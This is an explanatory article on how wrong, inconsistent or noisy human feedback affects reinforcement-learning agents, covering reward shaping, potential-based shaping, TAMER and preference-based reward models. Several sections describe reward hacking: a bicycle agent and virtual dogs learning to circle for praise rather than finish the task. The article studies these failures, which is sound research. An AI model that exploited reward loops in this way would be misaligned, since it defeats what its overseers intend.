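# How wrong or inconsistent human guidance harms learning agents

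## Four ways to guide a learning agent, and how people get them wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a board game, a simulated kitchen or a robot's workbench. The environment gives it a numerical reward for some outcomes, and over many attempts the agent comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. The method is general but slow. A complex problem can take millions of interactions, as Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) note in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. People can speed up learning by praising or scolding the agent, telling it what to do, showing it how, or forbidding certain moves. They also make mistakes, and the effect of a mistake on the agent depends a good deal on how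 the guidance enters the learning process.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), sets out the basic terms. At each step the agent is in a *state*, meaning the situation as the agent perceives it. It picks an *action*, moves to a new state and receives a reward. The *task reward* comes from the environment rather than from a person. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the optimal policy collects the most reward over the long run.

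Many agents arrive at a policy indirectly, by way of *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent left, $a$ the action it took, $r$ the reward it received and $s'$ the state it reached. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the best value available in the new state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one error moves the estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of future rewards relative to immediate ones.

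### The two-door task

An agent starts in a hall with two doors. It chooses a door, enters the room behind it, and takes the room's only exit to receive a prize. The prize is 10 on the left and 2 on the right, and opening a door gives no reward. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so a prize one step away counts in full. The true Q-values in the hall are therefore 10 for the left door and 2 for the right, and the optimal policy is to go left.

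If every estimate starts at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the agent goes left three times, the prize's effect on the estimates spreads back one step per visit to the decision that earned it. On the first trip, the door's value stays at 0 because the room beyond it still has an estimated value of 0, while the exit's value rises to 5. On the second trip, the door's value moves halfway towards 5, reaching 2.5, and the exit's value rises to 7.5. After the third trip, they are 5 and 8.75. A person watching the hall can judge the choice of door long before the prize affects its value.

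Suppose the agent's first two trips go right instead. The right door's value is then 0.5 and the left door's is still 0. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will keep going right and never find the 10. Agents therefore need *exploration*, which means sometimes trying actions that look inferior. One common rule (ε-greedy) takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with small probability ε. Another (softmax) gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so it tries lower-valued actions often when the estimates are close and rarely when they are far apart. At the true values of 10 and 2, softmax would pick the right door about once in 3,000 visits.

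The person in this task sincerely believes that the right door is better, perhaps because someone swapped the prizes last week, and will act on that belief every time the agent reaches the hall. The agent could discover the mistake by trying each door once, since the left door gives 10 and the right door gives 2. But it will correct the mistake only if it still tries the left door and lets the 10 it finds there count against what the person told it.

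### Where guidance enters the learner

The same false belief can reach the agent through four channels.

| Channel | What the person supplies | Where it enters | The two-door mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A number or a verdict on the agent's behaviour | The objective, which the agent tries to maximise | Praise whenever the agent opens the right door |
| Advice | A statement of what to do | The choice of action | "In the hall, go right" |
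| Demonstration | A performance of the task | The training data that the agent imitates | The person walks through the right door and out |
| Constraint | A limit on behaviour | The set of allowed actions | A ban on the left door |

*Evaluative feedback*, a person's verdict on something the agent has just done, is the least settled of these. Some designers treat a press on a "good" button as a quantity for the agent to accumulate, which makes it reward in the full sense. Others treat it as a sign that the action was correct, which the agent may use when choosing actions without changing its objective. Harnack and colleagues list four parts of a learner that a teacher's input can modify: the reward function, the policy, the exploration process and the value function. The person pressing the button may not know which of these it modifies.

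Authors also divide the channels differently. Najar and Chetouani define advice as any teaching signal that a person can communicate without carrying out the task. This includes evaluative feedback, instructions and general constraints, but not demonstrations. Some papers they cite count demonstrations as advice too, while another uses the word only for suggesting an action when a given condition holds. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use "feedback" as the umbrella term, covering demonstrations and corrections. They surveyed 141 papers and proposed nine dimensions for sorting them, because the field had no common classification. Two papers on "learning from advice" may therefore use very different learning mechanisms, and the mechanism determines how a mistake in the guidance affects the agent.

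### Random and systematic error

A teacher might judge the agent's choice of door and get each verdict right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. This probability is the teacher's consistency, $C$. A single verdict is then wrong 30% of the time, but the majority of eleven verdicts on the same door is wrong only about 8% of the time. Such mistakes are *random error*, and repeating the judgment reduces their effect.

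The person who mistakenly believes the right-hand door is correct will get all eleven wrong, and all eleven will agree. This is *systematic error*, in which the same mistake occurs whenever the same situation recurs, so repetition strengthens it. If we judge by agreement alone, this teacher looks more reliable than the one who is correct 70% of the time.

Algorithms often assume that a teacher's errors are random because the mathematics is easier. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues used $C = 0.7$ and treated every verdict as independent, but acknowledged in a footnote that a teacher who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Simulated teachers can also hide such repeated errors. Harnack and colleagues point out that human feedback varies in accuracy, availability, bias, knowledge and delay, and drifts over time, which makes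 it hard to isolate the effect of any one teaching strategy. Researchers therefore often replace the person with a trained agent or a hand-written rule. If a coin toss determines when the rule errs, the experiment includes only random errors.

A hand-written rule can be right in general but wrong in some situations. Harnack and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to reach a target. Their automatic teacher flagged any movement that took the hand further from the target, and the arm then undid the movement and tried another. This guidance works well in open space, but the arm may have to back away from the target to get around an obstacle, and a teacher that flags every such movement could trap it. The researchers therefore capped the chance of feedback at 99% per step, so the arm could occasionally move without correction. People often give similar advice, which was right where they learned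 it, without saying when it applies.

### Contradiction and silence: Cobot

Other faults show up only when real people teach for a long time. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a learning agent of that name into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community whose members met and chatted in virtual rooms. From May to October 2000, Cobot chose every few minutes among nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a "roll call" (a local word game) or staying silent. Anyone present could reward or punish it by command, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker reward or punishment. Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, User M, gave it 594 times.

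The users contradicted one another and their own earlier feedback. People on LambdaMOO valued novelty, so a routine that delighted them in its first week could irritate them later. The designers handled disagreement between users by having Cobot learn a separate set of preferences for each user and act on a mixture of the preferences of whoever was in the room, which also kept User M from dominating everybody else. They had no comparable solution for a user whose tastes changed, and described the result as learning a moving target.

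Cobot's average reward also fell over the experiment, even as it learned what some users liked. Its policy for User M, who liked roll calls, chose them with probability 0.99. User M and another devoted trainer, User S, gave less feedback as Cobot came to suit them, so the drop in reward didn't show that the agent was getting worse, whereas in an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem it would. Cobot also answered users' questions through fixed routines outside the learning system. When somebody rewarded one of those answers, the algorithm wrongly credited the last action it had chosen itself.

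How much harm this did is open to dispute. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) cite Cobot when they write that machines trained by people often lose what they had learned or pick up unintended behaviour that the trainers don't notice. That is harsher than the original report, in which Isbell and colleagues found that Cobot's policy matched the preferences of users who had clear ones. For most other users the policy stayed close to random choice, which Isbell and colleagues attributed mainly to how little feedback those users had given.

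### Correct guidance that the learner misreads

Cederborg and colleagues also credit the Cobot project with observing that people give more reward than punishment. The *Cobot* paper itself reports no ratio, but Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) measured one in a laboratory study, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot running ordinary Q-learning, to bake a cake. The teachers could use the mouse to send any reward between −1 and +1 at any moment. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Sophie's progress cannot explain this, because most participants already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child, or may have given up on punishment because a Q-learner shows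 no immediate reaction to it, so Sophie seemed to ignore them.

The participants also used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. They could attach a reward to a particular object, and the instructions described these rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. No step of the recipe ends with an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, so the reward can only have meant "use this next". For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. The algorithm applied each reward to the current situation and what had led up to it, so a good hint about the bowl could strengthen whatever Sophie had just done.

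This fault differs from a false belief about doors because the teacher is right and the harm comes from how the agent interprets the guidance. It is also easier to fix, since the designer can add a channel for what people are trying to express. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the agent to accept guidance about its next action and found significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second user study. Cederborg and colleagues mention a similar remedy for excessive praise, which was to give teachers a separate button for motivation. Teachers then used the evaluation channel less for encouragement.

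Sophie's teachers gave more feedback as training went on, apparently because they came to see that it worked, while Cobot's users gave less. But Sophie's teachers were in a single session that paid between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie baked, whereas Cobot's users were amusing themselves over months, so neither trend looks like a general rule of human teaching. Silence is common in any case. In Cederborg and colleagues' experiment, 26 people watched recorded games of Pac-Man and were asked to judge each move, but they gave no feedback about 30% of the time. An algorithm has to treat that silence as approval, disapproval or no information.

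Whether people give an action positive or negative feedback can depend on more than the action itself. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain cells. The dog behaved badly, passably or well for two rounds, then took the same passable route in the third round in every case. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that route +9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well. Each group was reasonably judging whether the dog had improved, but the ratings are contradictory for a learner that records feedback only by state and action. Timing adds a smaller distortion, because people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late and a fast robot may be doing something else by then.

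The most thorough test of misreading also used virtual dogs. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train dogs to follow a path round a garden and into a house. Most participants praised steps along the path and scolded steps into the flowers. This works for a learner that takes praise as a sign of correctness, but one that tries to accumulate praise can do better than reaching the house by walking most of the path, cutting back through the garden, accepting the scolding and starting again. On a scale from −1 to +1 per step, that six-step loop earned an average total of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. Most participants did expect dogs to take later rewards into account. When asked directly, 92% thought a dog would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing at all.

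The loop was less of a problem when people taught one dog over several days, but it didn't disappear. On the last day, after two days of perfect performance, the dog set off round the loop, and 24 of 37 teachers still gave it more reward than punishment for doing so. In a longer series of experiments, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues let participants train live algorithms, some of which did maximise the praise they received. People still used praise to comment on the algorithm's latest step.

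## Human reward added to the task's own reward

The simplest way to use a person's feedback is to turn it into a number and add it to the environment's reward. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. If a step has task reward $r$ and human feedback $f$, the agent learns from $r + f$ using its usual update. Nothing else in the agent has to change, and the agent keeps no record of which part of the total came from a person.

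Designers add human reward to the task's own reward to speed up learning. Suppose the person in the two-door task praises the agent whenever it enters the right-hand room, and the designer counts that praise as a bonus of 9. With a learning rate of 0.5 and every estimate at 0, the first trip raises the right door's value to 4.5, because the bonus arrives on the same step as the choice of door. After three trips, the right door's value is about 8.9, while the left door's value after three trips without praise is 5. Correct praise would have favoured the better door, the left one, just as quickly.

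With more trips, the right door's value settles at $b + 2$, the bonus plus the prize, while the left door's settles at 10. The best choice under the combined reward changes once $b$ exceeds 8. At $b = 9$, the right door is worth 11 and the left door 10, and more experience only confirms that ranking as long as the person keeps giving the bonus. The agent's prediction errors shrink to zero, just as they would if it were learning the task properly. An agent that stores only the sum of the two rewards has no record that its task reward per trip has dropped from 10 to 2.

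The error also spreads to places where nobody gave feedback. If the agent had to walk down a street to reach the hall, it would value the walk at 11 and pass up a prize of 10.5 lying in the street.

Random error does less damage here than the mistaken person's steady 9, which averaging does not reduce. Suppose a teacher of consistency $C$ means to give +1 for the left door and −1 for the right. The teacher's average reward for going left is $C - (1 - C) = 2C - 1$, which is +0.4 when $C$ is 0.7, and for going right it is −0.4. A Q-learner with a small learning rate averages the teacher's rewards, and so learns a weaker bonus that still favours the correct door.

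A bonus $b$ below 8 cannot change the agent's final choice, but to set that limit the designer would have to know the difference between the doors' true values, which the agent is there to find out. Withdrawing the bonus after a while works better, but it fails if the bonus has kept the agent from ever trying the left door. In that case the right door's estimated value falls to 2, which is still higher than the left door's initial 0. If the agent already knows both doors, a single trip without the bonus lowers the right door's estimate from 11 to 6.5, and the agent switches to the left.

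### Extra reward that cancels out

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of extra reward that leaves the optimal policy alone however wrong the person is. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which rates how promising the state looks. For each move from $s$ to $s'$ the agent then receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the task reward. This is *potential-based shaping*, and the proof that it is safe rests on a cancellation. Along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the discounted contributions add up to

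$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state in between is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. The term for the last state disappears if discounting makes it negligible or if that state has a potential of 0. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Every action available in a state therefore loses the same amount of value, and the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

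In the two-door task, the person's belief might be encoded as a potential of 9 for the right-hand room and 0 everywhere else. The agent gains 9 on entering the room and loses 9 on leaving it, so the right door is worth $9 - 9 + 2 = 2$ and the left door is still worth 10.

The final state's zero potential is easy to overlook. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) note in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that in tasks with a final state, the designer has to remove the leftover term, for example by setting that state's potential to zero. Without that correction, if the person attached the 9 to the spot where the right-hand prize lies, no later step would take it back, and the right door would be worth 11 again.

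Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that if a designer doesn't know how actions lead from one state to another, only a potential-based bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a flat bonus of 5 for the right-hand room isn't potential-based, but the left door is still the best choice. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the converse rests on an assumption about the environment's dynamics, which later work weakened.

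The guarantee covers only the final optimum, not the time the agent loses on the way or whether it explores enough to get there. With the potential of 9, the first trip to the right still raises that door's value to 4.5. The value then rises to 5 and sinks towards 2 as the agent learns about the loss on leaving, but it never falls to 0, the value of the untried left door. If an agent always takes the higher-valued door and tosses a coin when they tie, it settles on the wrong door half the time without guidance and three times in four with this potential. An ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 does escape, but it tries the left door on only about one visit in twenty and needs two such trips before that door's value changes, so it can easily waste forty visits.

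According to the same course notes, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding the potential to the agent's starting Q-values brings the same advantages as shaping. In the two-door task, for example, if the designer drops the extra reward and starts the Q-value for the right-hand room's exit at 9 instead of 0, the first trip again raises the right door's Q-value to 4.5. A mistaken potential therefore does the same harm as a wrong starting Q-value, and the agent can correct it wherever it gathers experience.

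### Potentials for actions

People tend to judge what an agent does more than where it is. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore let the potential depend on the action as well:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The sum now leaves $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions and so can change their ranking. The agent has to add the potential back when choosing an action, by taking the one with the highest $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$.

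Suppose the person gives "go right in the hall" a potential of 9. All learned values start at 0, so the right door leads by 9 to 0 and the agent follows the advice. As the agent learns, the right door's learned value falls to $2 - 9 = -7$. Adding the 9 back gives 2, so the agent goes left once it has learned that the left door is worth 10. Without this addition, even good advice can lead to a mistake. If the person had correctly given the left door the 9, its learned value would be $10 - 9 = 1$, and an agent that didn't add the potential back would choose the right door, which has a learned value of 2.

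### Turning arbitrary praise into a potential

Pressing a "good" button gives the agent a reward rather than a potential, and converting that praise into a potential by hand can cancel the encouragement. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in each. If the action leads from one of these states to the other, then without discounting the extra reward on that step is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the expert's encouragement is lost. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gave this example and proposed having the agent learn the potential from whatever reward the person gives.

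In their method, *dynamic potential-based advice*, the agent learns a second set of values, $\Phi$, alongside its Q-values. It trains $\Phi$ on the person's reward with the sign reversed. Once these values settle, on average

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R_{\text{person}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a'),$$

and rearranging gives $\gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = R_{\text{person}}(s,a)$. The potential-based reward then equals, on average, the reward that the person wanted to give. Because the potential changes during learning, the agent computes each payment from two successive estimates of it. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent need only add back the potential's initial value, $\Phi_0$, when choosing an action. If $\Phi$ starts at zero there is nothing to add, and the agent can simply follow its learned values.

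These two properties cannot both hold. If the extra reward ends up equal to the person's reward, and the agent follows the learned values without correction, the result is the same as plain reward shaping. In the two-door task, praise of 9 for going right gives that choice a potential of −9. The agent gains $0 - (-9) = 9$ when it enters the room and loses nothing when it leaves, so the right door is worth 11.

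Behboudian and colleagues found the step where the argument fails. The derivation sums the extra rewards from the start of learning, which leaves $-\Phi_0$. This is correct only for the first state and action the agent visits. For a decision at a later time $t$, the sum starts at $t$ and leaves $-\Phi_t$, so the agent must add back the current potential, whatever its initial value was. In the two-door task this gives $11 - 9 = 2$, the correct value.

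The flaw had gone unnoticed because the original tests used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid in which the task gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a bad expert gave 1 for every move away from it. The agent using the published method never settled on the shortest route, even when they raised its initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5, but the corrected version found it.

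When the expert was good, though, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Praise drives the potential further below zero as training goes on. The agent receives its extra reward when the potential is only slightly negative, but corrects for that reward using the latest and most negative value. It therefore subtracts more than it gained, which penalizes the actions the expert praised.

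### Keeping the two values apart

Their replacement leaves the task reward alone. In *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only, learns $\Phi$ from the person's reward as before, and combines them when it acts by choosing the action with the highest

$$Q_t(s,a) - \xi_t\,\Phi_t(s,a).$$

The minus sign undoes the sign reversal in $\Phi$, so praise counts in favour of an action. The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches 0. (Here $C$ is a number of episodes, not a teacher's consistency.) After that, the person's feedback has no direct effect on the choice of action, because the Q-values never included it.

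The PIES agent reached the optimal policy in the small grid with the bad expert's advice. It learned somewhat faster than the unadvised agent when the expert was good, though the unadvised agent needed few episodes anyway. The gain from helpful advice was clearer in two larger tasks, a 20-by-20 grid and cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

Behboudian and colleagues state that they chose the speed of the fade to suit the quality of the advice, using $C = 5$ for the bad expert and $C = 50$ for the good one. In the two-door task, an agent that already knew both prizes would still go right while $2 + 9\xi > 10$, which means for the first six episodes at $C = 50$ and only the first at $C = 5$. Six wasted trips do little harm here, but they might do more in a long or dangerous task. A designer who doesn't know how good the teacher is has to pick a single speed. The experiments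 show that PIES can cope with bad advice at one speed and benefit from good advice at another, but they don't show that one speed can do both. PIES also depends on exploration, because an agent that has never tried the left door still won't prefer it after the advice has faded.

These tests also provide little evidence about inconsistent people, because their experts were fixed rules that rewarded the same moves every time. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues did let people advise a game-playing agent live through a potential-based method in *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*. But the proposal for dynamic advice left inconsistent human reward to future work, on the grounds that it is harder to show that $\Phi$ settles when the reward it learns from is inconsistent.

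### Circling for praise

While mistaken praise for a door makes the agent miss a better prize, praise for real progress can stop it from finishing the task at all. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to its goal. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly. This is a *reward cycle*, a sequence of steps that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. Cycles appear when the person rewards steps forward but doesn't penalize steps back enough.

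Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem in the 20-by-20 grid, where the agent started in the top left corner and the goal was in the bottom right. When they gave the agent a reward of 1 for every move right or down, without using a potential, its performance got worse with practice because it could earn more by never reaching the goal. With their discount factor of 0.99, stepping right and left forever is worth about 50, while the 38 steps to the goal are worth about 32, including a goal reward of 1.

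A potential equal to the number of squares the agent has moved right and down prevents this. The agent gains about 1 for each step forward and loses about 1 for each step back, so a round trip adds no net reward. The cancellation proof applies to every loop, because a path that ends where it began has the same potential at both ends.

Cycles do less harm in tasks where the goal is to keep going indefinitely. In cart-pole, the agent with unprotected extra reward kept the pole up for 9,511 of a possible 10,000 steps by the end of training, compared with 5,115 for the agent without guidance. Even there, the extra reward can conflict with the task. It was given for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, so a perfectly still pole would earn none.

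Real teachers readily create cycles. In Ho and colleagues' virtual dog-training study, the loop through the garden earned most dogs a net reward. The researchers found two common styles of feedback. Fifteen of the 39 participants praised correct steps and scolded incorrect ones. Another sixteen praised almost any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog could collect praise just by pacing back and forth. Eleven of those sixteen had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most knew where the dog was supposed to go. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Ho and colleagues found that only one participant gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

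The choice of rewards doesn't explain this. Ho and colleagues ran the task again with 80 people. Half could use only physical treatment, from a shock to a biscuit, and half only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second. A long run of correct behavior seems to help a little. When 41 people trained a dog that then performed perfectly for seven days in a row, their average total for the garden loop fell to +0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But they still praised each correct step along the path, so other loops could still have given a positive total.

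The most direct evidence comes from three experiments, each with 180 participants, in which people trained algorithms live as they controlled a dog in a game. Training lasted ten game days, each ending when the dog reached the house or had taken ten steps. Four of the six algorithms were designed to maximise praise, two by trial and error and two by planning ahead with a model of the garden. The other two treated praise as evidence of which actions the teacher considered correct, which is also the idea behind policy shaping. In simulations, all six learned successfully from a teacher that punished steps backwards or into the garden and saved its large reward for the house.

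Participants got all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but only the two that treated praise as evidence reliably went into the house. Among the other four, the planners did worse than the trial-and-error learners in all three experiments. Ho and colleagues explain that a learner that is better at maximising praise is also better at exploiting loops. Participants could see the dog turn back just short of the door, yet they didn't reduce their praise for the path, and in the first experiment they gave the planners slightly more of it. The pattern held when the algorithms stopped making random exploratory moves, and also when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

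None of these learners had a task reward of its own, so the experiments don't show how often praise would outweigh one. The loop in the first study gives a rough idea of how large a task reward would need to be. Each six-step lap earned an average of +1.20, so at a discount factor of 0.99, endless laps are worth about 20. The largest single reward a participant could give was 1, so the task's own reward for entering the house would have to supply most of the 20 needed to draw a learner with this discount factor indoors.

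## Human judgements as the only objective

Many agents have no task reward that could outweigh misplaced praise. Nobody can write a formula for a natural-looking walk or a helpful answer, so designers let people's judgements define success. In the two-door task, this would mean removing the prizes. The agent would go through a door and learn only from a person's reaction. If the person wrongly believed that the right door was better, the agent would have no prize behind the left door to correct the mistake.

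### Predicting praise

Knox and Stone proposed the best-known agent of this kind in 2009. They called it TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the person's feedback for each action in each state. When the person gives feedback $H$, the agent computes the error

$$\delta = H - \hat H(s,a)$$

and adjusts its prediction to make the error smaller. It always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. People react late, so TAMER also has to match each piece of feedback to the recent actions that prompted it, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains.

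TAMER looks only one step ahead. According to *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), it assumes that the person has already considered the long-term consequences, so it neither plans nor explores methodically. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) defends this assumption by arguing that an observer has some idea where a behaviour will lead and can react within moments, whereas a task reward may come much later. It also concedes that people have limited judgement and get tired.

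TAMER looks only one step ahead and never adds up feedback, so the +1.20 total for a lap gives it no incentive to circle for praise, as the virtual dogs did. But it does learn a teacher's false beliefs and act on them. If the teacher wrongly favours the right door and always gives +1 for right and −1 for left, the predictions settle at those values, the error falls to zero, and the agent goes right every time. If a teacher correctly favours the left door but with a consistency of 0.7, the predictions settle at +0.4 for left and −0.4 for right. That agent chooses the correct door, but its predictions still miss every verdict by 0.6 or 1.4, so judging by prediction error would make it look worse trained than the agent with the mistaken teacher.

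People can still judge a task better than they perform it. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues combined TAMER with a deep neural network in *Deep TAMER* (2017) and had nine people teach an agent the video game Bowling. Each person played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for fifteen minutes. Every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. Someone who plays poorly can therefore give good feedback, although a false belief about the rules would affect both their play and their feedback.

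### Comparing two attempts

People find it hard to keep numerical ratings on a steady scale, so many systems ask them which of two short clips of behaviour is better. The learner then fits a *reward model*, a function that assigns a reward to each step, and trains its policy to collect as much of that reward as possible. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the total rewards of the two clips, the person prefers the first with probability

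$$p = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_0}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_1 - R_0 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The learner never observes the rewards. It observes only how often the person chooses each clip, and infers the difference between the clips' rewards from that.

Now suppose each answer flips with probability $\varepsilon$, because the person misclicks or loses concentration. The learner sees the first clip win with probability

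$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{or}\qquad q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $q$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. The estimated gap shrinks but keeps its sign.

In the two-door task, suppose a trip to the left is worth 10 to the person and a trip to the right is worth 2. The gap is 8, and the person chooses left 99.97% of the time. If 20% of the choices are flipped, left wins only 79.98% of the comparisons and the estimated gap falls to $\ln(0.7998/0.2002) \approx 1.39$, but the agent still goes left. A person who consistently believes the prizes are the other way round chooses right 99.97% of the time, so the estimated gap is −8 and the agent goes right.

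How well a reward model fits a person's judgements does not show whether those judgements are right. Reward models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the model assigned to each of the person's answers. After fitting, this loss is about 0.50 for the person with 20% of answers flipped and 0.003 for the consistently mistaken person.

Random flips can also change behaviour when the agent must choose between one outcome and several others, because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. Suppose the agent can take either one prize worth 8 or three prizes worth 1 each, and the person has compared each kind of prize only with an empty room. With 20% flips, the estimated values become 1.39 and 0.57. The three small prizes now total 1.71, so the agent chooses them over the large one.

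### Undoing noise at a known rate

If the designer knows how often rewards flip, the learner can correct for it. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe the noise with a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probabilities that each true reward turns into each observed one. With two possible rewards, $r_+$ and $r_-$, let $e_+$ be the chance that a true $r_+$ arrives as $r_-$, and $e_-$ the chance of the opposite error. The learner replaces each observed reward with a surrogate:

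$$\hat r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{after observing } r_+,\\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{after observing } r_-. \end{cases}$$

For verdicts of +1 and −1 with 20% flips, the surrogates are +1.67 and −1.67. An action that deserves +1 then receives $0.8 \times 1.67 - 0.2 \times 1.67 = 1$ on average, which is the true value. The correction also increases variance. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the experience needed grows with $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$, which makes it about 2.8 times as large at 20% flips as with no flips. The correction breaks down when the two error rates add up to 1.

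The correction matters most when the noise changes which behaviour is best rewarded. In their version of cart-pole, every step earns +1 and noise turns some of these rewards into −1. If more than half flip, each step loses reward on average, so the agent does best to drop the pole quickly. At a noise level of 0.7, a Q-learner scored 56.6 out of a possible 200 with the noisy reward, 177.6 with the correction and known error rates, and 172.1 when it had to estimate the rates. At 0.1, it scored 170.0 with the noisy reward and 165.8 with the correction and known rates, so there was little to correct.

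Results on Atari games varied more. With estimated rates and a noise level of 0.3, the average improvement across five games was 80.8%, but the score on Seaquest fell from 408.7 to 262.4.

Everitt and colleagues proved that any agent can go wrong if rewards may be corrupted in any way, so anyone trying to correct the rewards has to assume something about the corruption. Wang and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true reward, not on the state. To estimate the error rates, they also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same true reward. The learner observes the reward for each state and action repeatedly, takes the most common value as the true one, and counts the rest as errors.

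That procedure fails for the mistaken person in the hall. If the person praises the right-hand door ten times out of ten, the majority verdict is praise, so the estimated error rate is zero and the correction changes nothing. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals, but the noise still depends on the true reward rather than on the situation.

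### Simulated teachers with faults

Measuring how much faulty comparisons harm complex agents requires knowing the right answers, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated teachers that compare clips using a hidden true reward, and gave each teacher one fault. The first flips 10% of its answers. The second chooses with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close calls. The third is short-sighted: it multiplies rewards by 0.9 for every step before the end of the clip, so a reward ten steps before the end counts only about a third as much as one at the end. The fourth calls similar clips equal, and the fifth skips pairs in which neither clip shows anything good.

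Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They measured each agent's true return as a share of what the same kind of agent achieved with the true reward. Both algorithms did fairly well when every answer was correct, but they often did poorly with teachers that gave wrong answers, including the one that flipped only 10% of its answers. Declining to choose did not cause this damage. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, "equal" and skipped answers even led to better results than a perfect teacher that always picked a winner.

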